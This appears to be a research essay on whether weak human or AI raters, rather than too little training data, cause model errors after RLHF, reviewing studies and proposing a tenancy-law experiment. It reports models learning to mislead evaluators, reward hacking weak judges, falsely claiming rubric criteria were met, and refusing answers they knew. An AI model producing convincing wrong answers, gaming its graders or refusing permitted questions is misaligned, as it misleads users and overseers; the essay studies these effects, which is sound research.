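Researchers don't have to guess about investment when they compare a model with a specialised version of it, as Morrison and colleagues did. *FrontierMat* (2026), a test of research and development in materials science, includes such a pair. The open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 36.7%, and a version adapted to materials science scored 55.4%. Both answered questions in the same field, and the second was built from the first, so neither the field's checkability nor the original model's general ability can explain the 18.7-point gain.

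The adapted version scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra, which got 53.7% (95% confidence interval 48.9% to 58.4%). The adapted version may have reached its score through specialised training and GPT-6 Astra through greater general ability, so similar scores don't imply similar investment in a field.

The adapted model is called FrontierMat-Model, which suggests that the same team produced both the test and the training. If the training problems closely resembled the test, the gain would overstate how much the model had learned about materials science. Testing both versions in a second field, such as chemistry, would show how much of the gain was specific to materials science.

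## Experiments on raters with training effort held fixed

To measure the effect of oversight, researchers need to keep the field, the base model, the prompts and the amount of training the same, and change only how well the judge can tell good answers from bad ones. If error then differed, neither the developer's investment in data nor the difficulty of the field could explain it. Comparing a model with a specialised version of it keeps the field fixed but changes the training. The best-known study of how raters' mistakes affect a model did not run this experiment either.

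### Approval without improvement

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program. The program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, an average of 34 tests.

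Automatic substitutes for human raters supplied the rewards. For reading, one reward model was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, a program was rewarded if it passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

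People then judged answers from the model before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. The 35 reading evaluators had three minutes per question. The ten programming evaluators, who were students of computer science or electronic engineering, had ten minutes per program and could run the code. Each group judged both versions' answers to 250 questions.

| Measure | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
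|---|---|---|---|
| Change in answers approved | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Mistaken verdicts | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs, so evaluators had not become careless. One later program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its mistake was easier to find.

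In this experiment, Wen and colleagues compared a model before and after RLHF. They did not train one copy with strong raters and another with weak ones, and they acknowledge that they did not study evaluators of different abilities. They came closer in an additional experiment, which kept the training method the same but rewarded the model for correct answers instead of answers that raters would probably like. Correctness rose, and false approvals increased much less, which suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the effect.

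### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, found that the code for the reading experiment cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model did not see the passage at all. Because the language model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, the language model could learn little except how to sound convincing. The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

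Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward. After they supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but again withheld the full passages, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the choice of model or prompt also affected the original result.

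Chandna and colleagues showed that RLHF can make a model much more accurate on this task, but they did not repeat the human evaluation, so we don't know whether the model's remaining errors became more convincing. Wen and colleagues told them the information was limited deliberately, because real evaluators also work with limited information. That is a fair description of a hurried rater, but a weaker reason for hiding most of the passage from the model in training. The original experiment combined a poor judge with poorly prepared training data, and Chandna and colleagues fixed both at once, so we can't tell from either study how much each problem contributed.

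A later paper, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), also compared a model before and after RLHF and found a similar pattern. RLHF increased the share of responses with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On one of the paper's tests, RLHF also increased four kinds of misleading language, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements).

### Better and worse labels

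The most direct experiment would train one copy of a model on experts' judgments and another on laypeople's. No such experiment appears to have been published, although researchers have compared the judgments themselves. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), highly trained annotators and outside annotators compared the same 209 pairs of answers. On 85 pairs chosen mainly because the two groups disagreed, an AI judge agreed with the trained annotators 64% of the time and with the outside annotators 44% of the time. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that for 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. Neither result shows how much training on the better labels would change a model's errors.

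Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained models on labels whose quality they varied artificially. They started with one small model that summarised Reddit posts and another that answered requests for help. A larger model scored pairs of answers, and they treated its preferences as correct. They then corrupted a chosen percentage of those preferences and trained copies of each small model on them, keeping the prompts, answers and training method the same. They measured how often the larger model scored a trained copy's answer higher than the starting model's.

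Below 30% noise, corrupting another 10% of the labels lowered this win rate by less than 10 percentage points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Simple arithmetic helps to explain the difference. If a share *n* of the labels is wrong, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by

(1 − *n*) − *n* = 1 − 2*n*

of the total. That margin is 40% when 30% of the labels are wrong, 10% when 45% are wrong, and zero when half are. Training still helped at 45%. Gao and colleagues cite an estimate that 19–37% of crowd workers' preferences are wrong, a range in which moderately better raters might make only a modest difference.

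All three kinds of noise in the study were unsystematic. Some labels were flipped at random, some were more likely to be wrong when two answers were close in quality, and others came from scores with random errors added. None of the simulated raters consistently preferred confident answers or made-up citations. The results therefore provide little evidence about mistakes that most raters share.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied more realistic mistakes by having a weak model label examples for a stronger one. They trained a second copy of the strong model on correct labels as a comparison. The share of the gap recovered is

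(strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on language tasks labelled by a model at the level of GPT-2. GPT-4 recovered about half the gap between the weak model's performance and its own performance with correct labels. For example, if the weak model scored 60% and GPT-4 would score 90% with correct labels, recovering half the gap would mean scoring 75% with the weak model's labels. A training method that reinforced GPT-4's own confident predictions raised the recovered share to nearly 80%.

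The results were much worse for predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, the part of the study most like RLHF. Burns and colleagues also warn that a future model may imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated GPT-2's. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds a theoretical argument against training too long on weak labels, since the strong model can start to fit the supervisor's mistakes.

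### Weak and strong judges in medicine and science

The published experiment closest to the ideal comes from Scale AI. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained some copies of a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions and others to answer science questions. Within each field, the copies had the same prompts, rubrics and training settings, and differed only in which AI model judged whether an answer met each criterion. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B.

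A panel of three models, more capable than the judges and not used in training, checked the judges' decisions. At regular intervals, the researchers counted the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit but all three panel members rejected. The panel also compared the trained models' answers with the original model's, without using the rubrics.

| Measure | Medicine, weak judge | Medicine, strong judge | Science, weak judge | Science, strong judge |
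|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 92.1% | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credit that the panel rejected | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21% | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28% |
| Change in overall quality on a seven-point scale | −2.26 | −0.95 | −1.65 | −0.31 |

With training effort fixed, the stronger judge prevented about 1.3 points of decline in each field. The weak judge's mistakes followed recognisable patterns, such as giving full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes about a seventh as often.

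HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians, gave a less dramatic result. The medical model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps, then lost a quarter of its gain. The one trained with the strong judge kept improving and reached 0.316. A developer that used the weak judge but stopped training at the peak would have ended up with a score only about 0.02 lower than the strong judge's model.

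Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance. They also held the number of training steps fixed, not the cost. The strong judge was much more expensive to run, so a developer with a limited budget might have to choose between a better judge and more data.

Using a stronger judge did not make up for a bad rubric. In the medical experiment with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model for 85.8% of prompts when the panel followed the rubrics, but preferred the original model for 78.4% when it judged without them. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 9% to penalties for false or unwanted content. Even in HealthBench's rubrics, 76% of the weight goes to things an answer should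 contain.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a larger conflict in medical consultations. Training raised the answers' coverage of required content by five points but lowered their appropriateness by 28, and the answers became four times as long. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), models increasingly claimed to have met the rubric even when the requested explanation was missing, and the judge sometimes rewarded the claim. Such failures count as poor oversight if the rubric was poor because a physician overlooked something, but as too little investment if the developer did not pay a physician to write it.

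### When a better judge changes little

Two other studies suggest that a better judge doesn't always make a model much more accurate. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small model solve school maths problems, judge its own answers and train on those judgments. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its true accuracy went from 21% to 20%. In a control experiment with the same data and training method, Zhou rewarded only answers that matched the correct one. Accuracy rose by three percentage points, and the judge became no more lenient.

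Using the weak judge therefore reduced accuracy by only about three points, but it changed the errors a great deal. The judge accepted 65% of the model's wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards. The wrong answers also fooled judges from other developers more often, with Llama's acceptance rate rising from 48% to 57% and Gemma's from 76% to 92%.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning at length. When the model could reason, the gap between its own verdicts and its true accuracy was about 9 to 13 percentage points, compared with 74 in the main experiment. Having the judge work out its own answer before considering the model's also cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. *RLSR* (2025) found that a model could keep improving at integration problems even when the judge of its own work wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected about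 10% of answers.

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) ran 814 training experiments in which models of 7 to 8 billion parameters learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". They varied the grader, using the answer key, several AI judges, and graders with deliberate mistakes. Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions after training with a lenient judge and 11 after training with the answer key. The answer key mostly made it more willing to say "I don't know". The graders' knowledge of the right answers corrected only about one more answer per 100 new questions, because no grader was available for those questions.

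A strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, in a training set of 750 questions. Llama then refused 98% of new questions about former capitals that it had previously been able to answer. In a test using a grader about as lenient as the answer key, Yue and Vance changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers, and refusals rose from 5% to 90%. Llama still gave the right answer 94% of the time when the researchers prevented it from saying "I don't know", so it had not forgotten the capitals. Poor judgment can therefore make a model worse across a whole subject, even when the errors are obvious.

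These experiments confirm that the quality of judgment can affect a model independently of investment in data. The size of the effect ranges from about one answer in a hundred for factual knowledge to a large loss of quality with weakly judged rubrics. Nearly all the judges were AI models, so these figures may not hold for lay raters and lawyers.

### What kind of errors a field contains

Even without spending data, a model's errors can help a researcher distinguish weak oversight from neglect by the developer. If weak oversight caused the errors, raters like those used in training should approve many of them, and the errors should become more convincing during training. Errors caused by neglect are ones a competent rater would catch, but the developer never paid anyone to look for them.

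Some evidence supports the prediction about weak oversight. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that in 14 of 20 experimental conditions, at least 70% of the judges' mistakes were approvals of wrong answers. *OSReward* (2026), a study of AI judges of computer tasks, reports that 88% of mistakes were false approvals, and that these were concentrated in applications where the result was hard to verify.

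To test a field, researchers could collect a model's answers to the same questions before and after post-training. Specialists would identify the wrong answers and mix them with correct ones. Raters with the same background, time and tools as the raters used in training would judge the mixture without knowing which version of the model wrote each answer. A second group of competent raters would judge the same answers with enough time to look things up.

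| Raters like those used in training | Competent raters with enough time | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Catch most errors from both versions | Catch most errors | Nobody looked, or the model had too little data |
| Approve more errors after training | Catch most errors | Weak oversight that better judges could have prevented |
| Approve more errors after training | Also approve many errors | Weak oversight that is difficult to fix by hiring |
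| Approve many errors, but no more than before | Catch most errors | Unclear, because neglect can also produce plausible errors |

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures "false trust", the share of approved answers that are wrong. This is useful to someone deciding whether to believe an approved answer, but it also depends on how many wrong answers raters see. Suppose raters in two fields approve 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If half the answers are wrong in the first field and 80% are wrong in the second, false trust is 25% in the first and 57% in the second, although the raters are equally good at judging. A better basis for comparison is the share of wrong answers that raters approve, which is 30% in both fields.

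A change during training in how often evaluators approve wrong answers is also more informative than a high rate at the end. Wen and colleagues' evaluators already approved between 30% and 47% of wrong answers before RLHF. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) applies the same logic to AI judges by tracking whether the training judge's scores diverge from a stronger judge's. If either judge is too generous by a constant amount, the gap between their scores does not grow.

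But errors can look more convincing on average even if no single error changes. Suppose a model makes 60 obvious errors, of which raters approve 10%, and 40 subtle ones, of which they approve 60%. They approve 30 in total. If training then fixes 50 of the obvious errors, raters approve 25 of the remaining 50, and the rate rises from 30% to 50%. Wen and colleagues reduced this problem by measuring false approvals only on questions that both versions got wrong. In Zhou's experiment, the number of wrong answers hardly changed, so fixing obvious errors could not explain the increase.

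Developers' neglect of a field is hardest to recognise when it produces plausible errors. A model trained on almost no text about a small town can still write a fluent but false statement that parking there is free after 6 p.m., because it learned in pretraining how parking rules are usually worded. A rater without the rulebook would probably approve the answer, even though the rules are easy to check.

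Training elsewhere may even make the model's errors in a neglected field more convincing. In Wen and colleagues' study, raters approved more wrong answers about the passages after the model was trained with a reward based on general conversations. That reward used no ratings of answers about those passages, although the truncated text makes this example less reliable. The test can also miss harm from weak oversight when raters would easily spot the errors, as with the model that refused to name former capitals.

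Finally, when a competent rater catches an error, we still don't know what would have prevented it. If property lawyers spot a wrong answer that lay raters approved, the developer might have avoided it either by hiring lawyers to judge answers or by training the model on more property law.

### Crossing rater skill with data

An experiment could separate those two remedies by varying both in one field. Researchers would train four copies of the same model to answer questions about tenancy law. Two copies would first learn from a small set of legal texts and worked examples, and the other two from a much larger set of the same quality. Lay raters would then judge the answers of one copy from each pair, and property lawyers the answers of the other. All four copies would have the same prompts, number of judgments and training steps.

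A separate panel of lawyers would grade the final answers without knowing which copy wrote them, and would need to count refusals separately. The researchers should also train several copies for each combination. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which tested a method for teaching models to respond to stricter evaluators, found that the model learned the intended behaviour in only six of nine training runs. With one run per combination, that kind of variation could be mistaken for an effect of the raters.

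The table gives the percentage of wrong answers under some invented outcomes.

| Outcome | Lay raters, little data | Lay raters, much data | Lawyers, little data | Lawyers, much data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only raters matter | 40% | 40% | 25% | 25% |
| Only data matters | 40% | 25% | 40% | 25% |
| Each helps separately | 40% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Each helps only with the other | 40% | 38% | 38% | 20% |
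| Either is enough | 40% | 25% | 25% | 24% |
| Neither matters | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

If only raters matter, the oversight explanation is right for this field, and spending money on more legal data of this kind would be a waste. If only data matters, the field's high error rate comes from neglect, and lay raters are good enough for training even if they make many mistakes. If each helps separately, both explanations are partly right, and the table shows how much error each remedy removes.

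Researchers can check whether the remedies depend on each other by comparing how much more data helps with each kind of rater. When each remedy helps much only in combination with the other, more data lowers error by 2 points with lay raters and by 18 with lawyers. A developer that tried one remedy at a time would wrongly conclude that neither helped much. When either remedy is enough on its own, more data lowers error by 15 points with lay raters but by only 1 with lawyers, so the developer should buy whichever is cheaper.

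More data could also make the model worse with lay raters and better with lawyers. This might happen if the model learned from the extra legal text to make its wrong answers sound more authoritative, and lay raters rewarded those answers. To test this, new lay raters could judge wrong answers from both copies. If the explanation is right, they should approve more of the ones from the copy with more data.

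If neither matters, the cause might be that the base model is too small, the questions are unusually hard, or the lawyers are no better than laypeople at judging these answers. Before training starts, researchers can rule out the last possibility by measuring how accurately both groups judge answers with known faults.

Keeping the number of judgments equal makes the lawyers' versions more expensive. To help a developer decide how to spend a fixed sum, the experiment would need a fifth version, with enough extra lay judgments to cost as much as the lawyers'. The experiment would also measure only the direct effect of rater skill, because it fixes the amount of data.
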